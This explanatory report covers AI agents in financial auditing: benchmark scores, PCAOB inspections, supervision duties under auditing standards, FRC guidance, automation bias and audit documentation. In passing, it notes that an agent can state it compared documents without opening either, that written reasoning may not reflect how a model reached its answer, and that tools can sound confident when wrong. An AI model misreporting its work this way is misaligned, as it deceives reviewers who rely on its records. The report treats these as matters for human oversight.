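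Another 45 tasks tested how well AI models review completed workpapers. Ten models each received the same set and had to correct any errors while preserving what was right. Before review, 13 of the 45 workpapers passed under strict scoring. After review by Claude Opus 5.5, 28 passed, and partial credit rose from 87.34% to 94.57%. The weakest reviewers raised the number of passes only to 15. Every model improved the average, but some individual workpapers came out worse. A second AI system can therefore catch many errors, but even the best reviewer left at least one error in 17 workpapers.

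The agents' median times ranged from seven to twelve minutes depending on the type of workpaper, while auditors estimated that the same work would take two to twelve hours by hand. The estimates leave out senior review and correcting mistakes, so the real saving is smaller. Agents also tended to explain their steps at length, in sentence fragments, without making clear what the evidence showed, which would slow a reviewer down.

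The test has important limits. Its companies are fictional, and the agents could not ask questions or request missing documents. Someone else had already assessed the risks and chosen the procedures. Huang and colleagues also scored only the parts of workpapers that have well-defined correct answers, which excludes much of what auditors mean by judgement. They do not report on inventory valuation, warranty provisions or going concern, the areas where Aldermoor's auditor would most need judgement.

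Several of the researchers, including both lead authors, worked at Modus, the audit AI start-up. The finding that agents are fast but still need professional review suits a company that works with accounting firms. However, they released the tasks and marking code, so others can check the scores.

Scores on accounting work are lower than those on auditing. Benchek and colleagues gave nine models 160 bookkeeping and month-end tasks at ten fictional companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of tasks completely right in all eight attempts. The models were mostly older and the tasks were different, so the two sets of scores do not contradict each other. But in both tests, agents that completed much of a task often failed to complete all of it.

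### From one workpaper to a whole audit

An audit opinion covers the accounts as a whole, so it matters how often every workpaper is sound. Suppose an agent with Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate completes Aldermoor's eight workpapers, and each passes with probability 0.69 regardless of the others. The chance that all eight pass is

0.69 × 0.69 × … × 0.69 (eight times) = 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. In roughly 19 audits out of 20, at least one workpaper would fail.

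The true figure could be higher or lower. Workpapers differ in difficulty, which lowers the chance that all eight pass. If four passed 95% of the time and the other four 43% of the time, the average would still be 69%, but all eight would pass in only about 3% of audits. Passes may also cluster, because a company with tidy records makes every workpaper easier, and this would raise the chance that all eight pass.

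The same work scores higher with partial credit. Eight workpapers contain about 80 checked points in total, and an agent that gets 95.84% of them right misses about three.

Missing a point on a rubric is also different from missing a material misstatement. Suppose the agent checks a £40,000 payment from one of Aldermoor's customers against the company's own receipts report instead of the bank statement. The workpaper fails, but the payment may be real. The audit misses a material misstatement only if the accounts contain one, the agent's mistake conceals it and no later check finds it. A workpaper can also meet all ten points on the rubric and still contain a serious error elsewhere.

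Still, a failed workpaper matters even if Aldermoor's accounts are correct, because an opinion based on the wrong document may lack sufficient appropriate evidence.

### Recognising fraud

Fraud is a harder test of scepticism because someone has tried to make the evidence look right. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with three tasks, built from 84 real cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts or its auditing. The scores need careful interpretation.

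In one task, a model sees a company's original and corrected figures and decides whether management explained its results correctly. Five of the eight models scored 100%, but so would a model that always answered "wrong", because the explanation was wrong in all 34 examples. In another task, the model reads a description of the misconduct and assigns it to one of five types. GPT-5.5 did best with 52.2%, compared with 37% for always choosing the most common type.

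The lowest scores came from a task in which models read a passage from a company's report and decided whether it was misleading. The best score was 24.5%, and GPT-5.5 scored 4.1%. These results are weak evidence that AI lacks scepticism. All 294 passages were misleading, so the task could not measure how often a model would wrongly call an honest passage misleading. The models also often lacked the facts that made a passage misleading.

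The newspaper publisher Tribune, for example, reported that its revenue had risen by 2%, or $131 million. The passage did not mention that two of Tribune's newspapers had been inflating their circulation figures, so a human reader could not have detected this from the passage either. An auditor could have asked for the circulation records, but the models had no way to request further evidence.

The models' reasons reveal more than their scores. Premier Financial Bancorp, a group of community banks, had concealed loan losses and recorded fictitious loans. GPT-5.5 correctly called the company's passage misleading, but only because total assets of $62 million were implausible next to loans of $332 million. If the numbers had been consistent, the model might have accepted the passage.

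Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 checked for false statements but not for omissions. An agent that worked this way could confirm every sale of Aldermoor's obsolete parts without checking how many customers had returned them. The finding supports the concern that agents will complete the listed steps without investigating further, although newer models with access to a company's full records might do better.

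### How often human auditors fall short

The PCAOB's inspections provide the best public figures on human auditors. Like the workpaper rubrics, they assess whether the evidence supported the opinion more than whether the accounts were wrong.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) found serious deficiencies in 3 of 64 audits (5%), down from 18 of 64 (28%) in the 2024 inspection and 22 of 59 (37%) in 2023.

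These inspection results don't measure the error rate across all of EY's audits. In 2025 inspectors chose 48 of the 64 audits mainly because they saw a higher risk of problems, 12 at random and 4 for special topics. They reviewed only part of each audit, generally the more complex or risky areas. In 2024, 17 of the 18 deficient audits were in the risk-based group, where 35% were deficient, compared with 1 of the other 16 audits.

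A deficiency also doesn't usually mean that the accounts were wrong. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The Center represents audit firms, but its count is consistent with the PCAOB's own caution against assuming that a deficiency means the accounts were wrong.

Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI* that EY called its improvement the "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI. This is EY's own explanation, and it covers much besides AI. The firm also simplified its methods, dropped unnecessary steps and spent more on training and pay. Most of the inspected audits were of 2024 accounts and predate EY's 2026 AI agents, so the results are not evidence about those agents.

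Other large firms improved at the same time. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) puts the Big Four's combined rate at 8%, down from 20% a year earlier. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that chance explains EY's fall at 1 in 6,000. The article suggests that oversight may have become laxer after the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation. Inspections are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall reflects better audits. Treating 5% and 28% as a range is safer than taking the latest figure as the human standard.

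That range can't fairly be compared with the 31% of attempts that Claude Opus 5.5 failed, because inspectors look at finished audits, after managers and partners have corrected the file, while the agents' workpapers were first drafts. Inspectors also report a serious lack of evidence, whereas an agent can fail a rubric because of one wrong figure. The fair comparison would be with trainees' first drafts of the same workpapers. Huang and colleagues give no figure for these, because their auditors completed only a limited number of workpapers and varied in experience. It is therefore unclear whether the best agents are already more accurate than the trainees whose work they would take over.

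Human competence may change as agents take over that work. George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, warned in December 2025 that AI could erode auditors' scepticism and judgement, and that junior auditors would need new ways to acquire both (NYSSCPA, *PCAOB's Botic Flags Opportunities and Risks in AI*). Under AS 1000, auditors are expected to become competent partly through supervised experience, which trainees have traditionally gained by completing workpapers like Aldermoor's. If a firm gives all of these workpapers to agents, few of its new partners in ten years may have ever done the work they are supposed to judge.

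## Directing, supervising and reviewing work done by AI

Auditing standards let a partner delegate most of an audit, as long as someone directs, supervises and reviews the work. Standard setters wrote these conditions for teams of people who use software, and it is not obvious how they apply when the software does the work.

Under current rules, an AI agent is a tool. The people who use it are accountable for its output, and their firm must make sure it works. FRC guidance from March 2026 lets a UK firm review an AI tool's output less closely if tests show the tool is reliable. In one of the FRC's examples, nobody checks the tool's individual decisions, but people still carry out the tests that support the audit opinion. No regulator appears to have accepted an agent's conclusion on an important matter that no person has reviewed.

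### What the partner and the firm must do

ISA 220 (Revised) is the international standard on managing the quality of a single audit. Its text, which the Philippine standard setter reproduces in the AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)* (2021), makes the engagement partner "ultimately responsible, and therefore accountable" for meeting its requirements. The partner must be involved enough throughout the audit to have a basis for deciding whether the significant judgements and conclusions are appropriate. A partner who first opens Aldermoor's file on the evening of signing would struggle to show that involvement.

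The partner may assign some of these duties but not others. If the standard uses the phrase "shall take responsibility for" about a task, suitably skilled team members can perform it. New Zealand's standard setter, the XRB, explains that the partner must otherwise fulfil the requirement personally, though other people can supply information. Direction, supervision and review can be assigned, so a manager may review the trainee's work on Aldermoor's stock. But the partner must personally determine that the team has the competence and time to do the audit.

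The US standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1201*, describes supervision in more detail. Supervisors must explain the purpose and extent of each procedure, tell team members to raise significant issues, and review whether the work was done, achieved its purpose and supports the conclusions. They supervise more closely where the risk of misstatement is higher or a team member is less able. The partner must personally review enough of the file to determine that the judgements and evidence are sound, as AS 1000 also requires. Help from managers does not "replace or reduce" this responsibility. A US partner who read only the exceptions that an AI agent flagged would comply only if those exceptions happened to include every significant judgement.

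ISQM 1, the international standard on quality management, requires the firm itself to run a system that gives reasonable assurance that its people follow the standards and that its reports are appropriate. The US counterpart, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026. It requires a firm to identify the specific risks to its practice and design responses to them, according to *Audits* (2024). The PCAOB amended QC 1000 in September 2026, and the SEC approved the changes on 2 November.

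Two of the changes that the PCAOB (2026) announced could matter a good deal for AI:

- A firm that finds a deficiency in one audit must consider whether other audits have a similar one, but only if the deficiency caused, or could cause, a lack of evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. A trainee who relies on a company's own receipts report instead of a bank statement affects a few audits. An agent with the same habit could affect hundreds, and the firm would have to look for the error in all of them.
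- When a firm has several responses to the same risk, it can take them all into account in deciding whether its system is deficient. It could therefore argue that careful human review makes up for weak testing of an agent. This argument works only if the reviewers catch what the agent gets wrong.

The amendments also let firms assign certain quality-control roles to people outside the firm, or divide a role among several individuals, but they do not provide for assigning a role to software.

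### Tool, team member, expert or another auditor

The standards have separate rules for several kinds of help that an auditor may use, so the auditor's duties when using an AI agent depend on how the agent is classified.

| If an AI agent were | Would it fit the definition? | What the auditor would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Yes | Make sure it suits the task, use it properly and evaluate its output |
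| A team member | No, because team members are individuals | Explain the work, supervise it and review it according to the risk and the member's ability |
| An expert | No, because an expert has skill in a field other than accounting or auditing, and AS 1201 requires a person | Agree the expert's tasks, review the expert's report and compare the findings with other evidence |
| Another auditor | No, because an agent is not an accounting firm | Give written instructions, review the planned procedures and the file, and obtain a written statement that the auditor followed the instructions |

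The written statement in the last row is useful because another firm is accountable for it. An agent could easily generate such a statement, but only the firm that ran the agent would be accountable for it.

Calling the agent a tool rightly keeps responsibility with the partner, but it can leave a gap in supervision. ISA 220 recognises that a partner may carry out a simple audit alone, and the requirements that depend on other team members then do not apply. Suppose Aldermoor's partner sends the trainees home after the stock count and runs the agents without them. Read literally, the standard treats the partner as doing nearly all the work personally, with almost no team to supervise or review. It would therefore require less supervision when the partner delegates more of the audit to agents.

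Standard setters can hardly have intended this result. The partner would still have to use the agents appropriately, stay sceptical and obtain enough evidence. But unlike the rules on teams, these duties do not specify who reviews what.

The sensible approach is to treat an AI agent as a tool when deciding who is responsible for its work, and like a junior team member when deciding how closely to check it. Whoever uses a spreadsheet is responsible for the answer, but it is reasonable not to supervise software that follows fixed steps, because the user chose the steps and can repeat them. An agent that values Aldermoor's stock needs closer checking because, like a trainee, it decides which records to open and when it has seen enough.

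The comparison with a junior is imperfect because an agent's ability varies less predictably from task to task, as the tests by Huang and colleagues showed. A manager who has watched a junior for a year has a fair idea of what the junior can do. With an agent, a firm would have to set the level of supervision for each task rather than rely on a general impression.

### Three risks to the audit

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is the most detailed account so far of how a firm can manage AI tools. The FRC wrote it for the technical teams that build the tools and the methods around them. It divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds.

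**Deficient output** is output from the tool that is wrong or incomplete. A large language model, the kind of AI behind most of these tools, can invent, omit or distort facts, reason badly or contradict itself. Agents add further problems because they work in several steps. An agent that runs out of room for its notes may repeatedly compress its original instructions until their meaning changes. Small errors can also grow as one component passes its results to the next.

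People can cause deficient output too. In one of the FRC's illustrations, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's controls one by one and then give an overall rating. Nobody asks it to look for weaknesses that the controls share, so the overall rating may be too favourable even if each assessment is right.

An auditor can misuse the output of a tool that worked correctly by misunderstanding what the tool was meant to do. Suppose a tool searches Aldermoor's contracts for leases and summarises the ones it finds. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of everything in the contracts may not look for other obligations that might belong in the accounts, such as a promise to clean up a site.

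**Non-compliant methodology.** The tool works and the auditor follows the firm's manual, but the manual allows work that does not meet auditing standards. For example, it might count a quick automated check of every sale as stronger evidence than it is. This risk could be the most damaging of the three because every team that follows the manual repeats the mistake, and a reviewer who checks the work against the manual won't find it.

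### Four ways to reduce the risks

Against deficient output, the FRC describes four groups of measures:

1. **System design and development.** The firm splits a complex task into steps, makes the tool cite its sources, sends calculations to ordinary software and limits what an agent can do without permission. It can also have one model check another.
2. **Certification.** Before release, the firm tests the tool for a particular use, including unusual cases and known weaknesses. It may test again when a supplier updates the model or when the tool starts to perform badly.
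3. **Staff education and governance.** The firm teaches auditors when to use the tool and how it tends to fail. It can require them to use instructions that specialists have written and tested.
4. **Human review and oversight.** Competent people check the final output. With an agent, they may also check intermediate results or authorise certain actions along the way.

Certification matters more for AI than for most software because auditors often cannot inspect how a model works. Suppliers rarely disclose their training data, so the firm has to rely on testing the model's output. This is harder for small firms, which buy more of their tools. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) reports that leaders of small firms hesitate to buy tools because they want to avoid scrutiny from regulators.

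A firm uses professional judgement to decide how much to do under each heading, and more of one measure can justify less of another. If a tool performs consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, the FRC accepts that they may review its output less extensively. More review may be appropriate if auditors write their own instructions for the tool, because central tests are then a weaker guide to how it will perform.

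The guidance also allows a firm to accept a tool that sometimes fails, provided that the audit as a whole becomes safer. It gives no numbers, but invented ones show how this could work. Earlier, the tests of Aldermoor's inventory could have a detection risk of at most 12.5%. Suppose that a conventional sample would miss a material error 20% of the time. An agent that tests every item misses only 2% when it works properly, but one time in ten it fails completely and would miss any error. Its detection risk is

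(0.9 × 0.02) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.118

or 11.8%. The agent is better than the sample and just good enough for Aldermoor. If it failed 15% of the time, its detection risk would be 16.7%. That still beats the sample, but the auditor would need further tests. So the firm's case depends on knowing the failure rate, and a rate measured on tidy test companies may be too low for a company with messy records.

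### Board minutes and sales contracts

The FRC works through two examples, which reach different answers on human review.

In the first, an AI tool summarises a company's board minutes so that the auditor can focus on the parts that may reveal risks. The tool divides the minutes into numbered passages, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year and combines the results. It cites the passage that supports each statement. The firm tests the tool on companies of different sizes and sectors and allows only prewritten instructions. The auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate.

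The tool in the second example selects which sales contracts to test. It extracts terms that may make revenue hard to account for, such as refunds, bonuses and payments that depend on later events. It assesses the less clear-cut terms, and a separate component then calculates a risk score for each contract. The auditor tests every contract above a set score. The auditor also considers whether the results fit what the team knows about the company, answers questions the tool refers to a person, and watches for signs of a wider problem during the tests, but nobody has to check whether the tool scored each contract correctly.

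A summary gets a full human check, but a tool that helps decide what evidence the auditor collects does not. The main reason is that people thoroughly test the contracts the tool selects, and other procedures may also cover revenue. The hypothetical firm also knows how much assurance it needs from this procedure, so it can work out how accurate the tool has to be. In addition, reading a year's board minutes is quick, whereas checking every contract would defeat the purpose of the tool.

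One weakness of the contract tool, however, is that people see its false alarms but not its misses. Suppose Aldermoor has 500 sales contracts, of which 25 contain terms that could cause a misstatement. The tool selects 30 contracts, including 22 of the 25. The auditor tests these 30 and finds that 8 are harmless. Nobody opens the 3 risky contracts that the tool missed, and testing the 30 it selected may not reveal that they exist.

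This does not make the tool worse than the alternatives. A random sample of 30 would contain only one or two of the risky contracts on average, and an experienced auditor choosing 30 by hand would miss some too. But it means the quality of the selection depends on tests the firm ran before the audit began. The FRC acknowledges this, and calls performance in those tests a good proxy for performance in use because nobody reviews each contract.

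### How far human review can recede

The limits in the two examples could change. The FRC accepts that a more complex system might in theory summarise minutes so reliably that the auditor would not have to read them. Its hypothetical firm decides against this because it doubts that current models are consistent enough and because having someone read the minutes is more efficient, but both reasons could weaken as models improve.

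The AI tool doesn't decide what the auditor concludes in either example, though. The auditor uses the summary to assess risks and the contract scores to decide where to look. KPMG's trial agents went further and drafted preliminary conclusions, as the agent in Aldermoor's audit does. The contract example alone doesn't justify accepting a finished workpaper that nobody has read.

The general approach still helps with Aldermoor. Matching thousands of invoices to dispatch notes is repetitive, and the firm can test an agent on past invoices for which it knows the right answers. The firm could therefore reduce or stop item-by-item review. The obsolete pump parts are different, because success on last year's parts may be little evidence of success on this year's. If their valuation is a significant judgement, as is likely given the amount, the partner needs a basis for deciding whether it is appropriate,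 however well the agent did in tests.

Level 3 also assumes that the agent will flag what needs human attention. In the contract example, the tool refers a question to the auditor when it is not certain enough. But the same guidance warns that AI tools can sound confident when they are wrong. The hypothetical firm tries to address this by including ambiguous contracts in its tests to see whether the tool flags them.

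A firm could also have someone check a random sample of the items that the agent did not flag. If a sample of 60 of Aldermoor's unflagged contracts were all harmless, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged contracts were risky. This check would catch a tool that often misses risky contracts. It would probably not catch the 3 misses among 470 contracts, so the auditor would still need other evidence about revenue.

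### What regulators and standard setters have said

The FRC said its guidance was the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. South Africa's regulator had issued a practice alert on generative AI the previous October (Acts Online, *IRBA Issues Staff Audit Practice Alert 11 on GenAI and Emerging Technologies*, 2025), so the FRC's claim is more likely to hold for agentic AI than for generative AI in general. The FRC stressed that people remain accountable for audit quality (Hinks, *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI*, 2026).

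The IAASB held eight roundtables on the subject in late 2025. The 243 participants included auditors, regulators, investors and academics. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports that participants expected AI agents to eventually coordinate audits from end to end and regarded a human in the loop as "non-negotiable", but did not agree on how much that human must do.

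The board left the requirements as they are and chose to publish guidance, which it can update faster than standards. According to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, the first of four guides is already available. The guide on using and overseeing AI tools within an audit, which is most relevant to Aldermoor's partner, is due in April or May 2027. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream* lists 17 outside experts who advise on the guides. Seven come from large audit firms, and others work for the FRC, the PCAOB and Canada's audit regulator, the Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB). Their joint involvement should make the guidance more consistent between countries, though it also gives the firms strong influence over how regulators will expect them to supervise AI.

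The PCAOB has moved more slowly. A staff paper in July 2024 found that firms used generative AI mostly for administration and research, and that they expected staff to supervise this work as closely as any other. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that by May 2026, dozens of letters to the PCAOB had put AI near the top of the problems it should address. Not all called for new rules. One letter, quoted in Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in*, warned that setting standards too early could hinder useful innovation, and asked for guidance on the existing ones.

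The PCAOB's current agenda largely follows that advice. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists a research project on technology, as well as planned staff guidance on companies' and auditors' use of "super intelligence". The PCAOB does not define the term there and seems to mean AI in general. None of its current standard-setting projects is specifically about AI, although the one on fraud may deal with technology.

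The IESBA's code of ethics requires all accountants who intend to use the output of technology to determine whether it is appropriate for the intended purpose. This rule supports the view that an AI agent is a tool, and it prevents accountants from blaming the tool when they put it to an unsuitable use.

Professional bodies have mostly offered practical help. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board is considering what guidance auditors may need on generative and agentic AI (Accounting Today, *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*). In the UK, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) advises auditors to start with the two examples in the FRC's guidance because the rest takes time to digest (*How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, 2026).

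These bodies broadly agree that existing standards apply to AI and that people stay responsible. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators takes a similar view and considers a human-led approach essential, according to Acts Online's *IFIAR* (2026). But none of them seems to have decided how much a person must review before an audit counts as human-led, or how the supervision rules apply to a partner whose team is almost entirely AI agents.

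A third open question, raised by the IAASB, is whether auditors must always understand how a tool turns inputs into outputs, or whether it is sometimes enough to evaluate the outputs. Always requiring that understanding would make many AI tools unusable, because even their developers cannot fully explain individual results. If evaluating outputs is enough, the standards would depend heavily on people's ability to recognise a bad output.

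### Whether people catch an AI system's mistakes

Experiments suggest that one way a reviewer can go wrong is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed about two in five of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed hardly any. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

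The participants were not auditors, who may be more careful because they could lose their licences. But a partner who reads only flagged items depends on the agent in much the same way.

Auditors can also trust AI too little. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, asked auditors to evaluate a complex estimate in a company's accounts. Each auditor received evidence that contradicted management's figure, either from a human specialist or from their firm's AI system. The experiment also varied whether management had based its figure on relatively objective or subjective inputs. Auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI system, especially when management's inputs were objective.

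In an audit, both errors can favour management, so they don't necessarily cancel out. If the agent reports no exceptions in Aldermoor's inventory, a reviewer with automation bias accepts the directors' figure. If the agent reports that the pump parts are worth much less than they cost and the finance director disagrees, a reviewer who distrusts AI may also accept the directors' figure. This risk is plausible but not established, because it is inferred from two very different experiments.

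The FRC recommends training on automation bias and suggests that reviewers may form their own view to compare with the tool's. For the pump parts, an auditor could look at recent sales and write down an estimate before opening the agent's workpaper. This should help with both errors, because the auditor would have their own reason to question the agent or the finance director. It would also take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

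## Audit evidence and the record of how it was obtained

To check an AI agent's work, a reviewer needs the evidence behind each conclusion and a record of how the agent used it. Auditing standards require both, whoever does the work, but they do not require an explanation of what happens inside a model. An agent's statement that Aldermoor's inventory has no exceptions is not enough by itself. The conclusion must rest on records about the company, and the audit file must let an outside auditor trace the conclusion back to those records.

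AI agents can test every transaction instead of a sample. This finds far more errors, but it can leave people with hundreds of items to investigate, possibly with less information about each one.

### What makes evidence good enough

ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, defines it as information the auditor uses in arriving at the conclusions behind the opinion. The Irish regulator's edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500 Audit Evidence* (2023), measures evidence in three ways:

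- **Sufficiency** is about quantity. An auditor needs more evidence where the risk of misstatement is higher, and less where the evidence is better.
- **Relevance** is about whether the evidence bears on the question. Photographs of Aldermoor's obsolete pump parts help to show that the parts exist, but not that anyone will buy them.
- **Reliability** is about how far the auditor can trust the evidence. It depends on the source, the kind of evidence and the circumstances in which the auditor obtained it.

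Under the standard, more evidence may not make up for poor quality. This matters for AI because an agent can gather more evidence with little effort. Another thousand entries from Aldermoor's stock ledger add little support if the ledger is wrong. An auditor who uses information from the company must therefore evaluate whether it is reliable enough, which can mean testing its accuracy and completeness. If two sources conflict, the auditor must do more work to resolve the conflict.

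The US standard, the PCAOB's AS 1105, uses the same three concepts. In 2024 the PCAOB amended it, along with a related standard, to cover technology-assisted analysis, which means analysing electronic information with software tools. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so they cover audits of calendar 2026. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), they do not specifically address AI, but several of them would affect an agent that analyses a company's records:

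- They specify what an auditor should consider when investigating items that a detailed test identifies. The old standards covered samples in detail, but not items that software picks out of a whole population.
- A procedure with several purposes must achieve each of them. An agent that scans sales to find risky areas has not also tested those sales unless the scan was good enough for that.
- Auditors must evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on, such as a customer's order stored in Aldermoor's system.

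ISA 500 is under revision. The IAASB (2026) published a new draft in August, with comments due by 15 December 2026, after taking comments on an earlier draft until April 2023. It aims to complete the final standard in the last quarter of 2027, according to its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026). The new standard would take effect about 18 months later at the earliest, so the existing one will probably apply to financial years that begin before mid-2029.

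The IAASB's draft standard on audit evidence would require auditors to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, while the current standard requires them only to consider both. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard setter, lists five attributes of reliable information: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Under the draft, information becomes audit evidence only after an auditor has applied procedures to it. The draft has no separate rules for AI, but an appendix gives guidance on using technological tools.

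### An agent's conclusion and the records behind it

Suppose the agent writes that Aldermoor's obsolete parts will sell for more than they cost. Read literally, the current definition makes this sentence audit evidence once the partner relies on it, because it is then information the partner uses. But the agent based it only on information in the files. The sales history, price list and customers' orders support the conclusion, and the agent's sentence adds no new fact about Aldermoor.

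Under existing auditing standards, a human auditor's spoken explanation is not, on its own, adequate support for a conclusion. It would be odd to accept an unsupported statement from an AI agent but not from a trainee.

The FRC's 2026 guidance allows for cases where an auditor relies on a tool's output as evidence, in which case the auditor must evaluate the quantity and quality of that evidence as well as the tool's reliability. An agent's output can therefore count as evidence in the same way as a recalculation, as the result of applying a procedure to identified records. Its strength depends on those records. If the sales history leaves out returned parts, even an agent that makes no mistakes will overstate demand.

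Tracing conclusions back to their sources also stops auditors from counting the same evidence twice. IAASA explains that consistent evidence from different sources gives more assurance than each item alone. If three agents read the same Aldermoor spreadsheet and agree that the parts will sell, the auditor still has only one source. Their agreement suggests that they read the spreadsheet correctly, but not that the spreadsheet is right. A written offer from a parts dealer would be a second source.

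Some outputs have no single source document. For example, an agent might forecast Aldermoor's warranty costs from thousands of past claims. The auditor can then check that the claims data is complete and accurate, and test how well the same method would have predicted costs in earlier years.

### The experienced-auditor test

Auditors need both good evidence and a clear record of what they did with it. ISA 230, the standard on documentation, therefore requires an audit file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand the procedures, their results, the evidence, and the significant matters and judgements.

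The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230 (Revised June 2016) Audit Documentation* (2025) defines an experienced auditor as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of auditing, the rules and the company's industry. The definition does not require any knowledge of machine learning, so a log that only a software engineer could follow would not meet the standard.

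The file must also identify the items tested, who did the work and when, and who reviewed it, when and to what extent. The US standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, has a similar test and requires the file to demonstrate clearly that the work "was in fact performed". This requirement is useful for AI because an agent can write that it compared two documents without opening either.

Recording who did the work is awkward when an AI agent did it, because both standards are written as if a person did. A sensible entry would name the agent, its version and the person who set it to work. If the entry named only the person, an inspector would wrongly think that person had compared thousands of invoices themselves.

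The test requires the outside auditor to understand the work, but not to be able to repeat it. Suppose an inspector opens Aldermoor's file in two years, after the supplier has withdrawn the model. The inspector cannot run the agent again, but can still follow the work if the file shows which records the agent compared, what it found and why the auditor accepted the result. An inspector can follow the work of a trainee who has left the firm in the same way, if the file documents it.

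Firms have little time to collect these records. UK firms must complete the audit file within 60 days of the audit report. In the US, the PCAOB has cut the limit from 45 days to 14, according to the Federal Register (2024). If a supplier keeps an agent's logs for only a month, the audit firm needs to copy them within that time.

### Which records to keep

The FRC's guidance *AI in audit* (June 2025) divides the documentation of AI tools between the audit file and a central record that serves all of a firm's audits. A firm can document more centrally when it uses a tool widely, but more belongs on a company's audit file when the team has adapted the tool to that company. The table applies this guidance and ISA 230 to the agent that valued Aldermoor's pump parts.

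| Record | What it would contain | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Design and testing | Why the firm chose the model, how it tested the agent, how it trained staff | Centrally |
| Version | The version of the agent and of the model inside it | Audit file, or centrally if controls block all but the latest approved version |
| Prompts, settings and data | The team's instructions, any changes to settings, the stock list and sales history, and how the team checked that they were complete | Audit file |
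| Sources | The numbers of the invoices and orders that the agent used | Audit file |
| Intermediate steps | Searches, calculations and any evidence against the conclusion | Audit file, where an outside auditor needs them to follow the work |
| Human decisions | Who reviewed the valuation, what they checked, what they changed and why | Audit file |

A firm that buys a tool may not be able to get all this information from the supplier. The FRC lets the firm rely on independent assurance that the tool works as intended. Some suppliers update their tools continuously without version numbers, and the firm must then document how it ensures the tool remains suitable. This concession is practical, but an inspector may never learn exactly which model was used to value Aldermoor's parts.

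Under the guidance, a firm may need to document less about a tool if staff check all of its output against the sources it cites. It seems to follow that at level 3, where people check little, the file has to contain much more about the agent. Tools that perform no audit procedures, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methods, may not need to appear on the file at all. The FRC includes tools that write first drafts of workpapers in this group. Aldermoor's agent drafts the workpaper but also tests the records, so the firm should document it as a tool that performs procedures.

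Deciding which intermediate steps to keep is harder. Under ISA 230, auditors need not keep superseded drafts or notes of preliminary thinking, and an agent can generate many pages of both for a single workpaper. Keeping everything would make the important steps hard to find.

When an auditor runs an AI agent more than once, the Financial Reporting Council leaves it to the auditor's judgement whether to document key aspects of every run or only of the last. But auditors must document how they dealt with information that conflicts with their final conclusion on a significant matter. Suppose the first run finds that a company's parts are worth £200,000 less than they cost, and a second run finds no problem. The auditor should document both, because the first run may have found something real. If auditors could leave out the first run, they could keep running the agent until it gave a convenient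 answer.

It also matters who writes each record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts the method of assurance engagements to claims about agents. Its example is an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent, a server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that delivers the emails each keep separate records.

For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, and the gateway's log shows that the email went out, but the server's log has no record of permission. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether a person gave permission. The agent's log alone would not have settled either case.

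At Aldermoor, a reviewer could use the same approach to check that the agent opened every sales invoice, by comparing its log with the access records of the system that stores the invoices. Tamper-resistant logs would protect existing entries, but they cannot show an action that no system recorded. Zhao notes a limit that applies even to perfect records, which can show that someone approved an action but not what that person understood.

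### Whether an agent's reasoning explains its answer

Many AI models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The FRC suggests that a tool could include this reasoning in its output, with references to the information it considered, so that auditors are less likely to misread the result.

The model's written reasoning may help a reviewer, but it does not prove how the model reached its answer. It can omit something that influenced the answer, or give a tidy argument for a conclusion the model reached in another way. The FRC's 2025 guidance accepts this limit. It requires explanations to suit the tool's purpose, and allows approximate ones that show how inputs affect outputs without revealing the model's inner workings.

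One of the FRC's examples shows how such an explanation can help. An AI tool looks for unusual accounting entries at a retailer and indicates which features made each one stand out. It flags several entries because their amounts are uncommon for their description and time of day. The audit team finds that the amounts are correct, which suggests that the other entries with that description may be the odd ones. The team examines those and finds genuine transactions with the wrong description. Without the explanation, it might have cleared the flagged entries and stopped.

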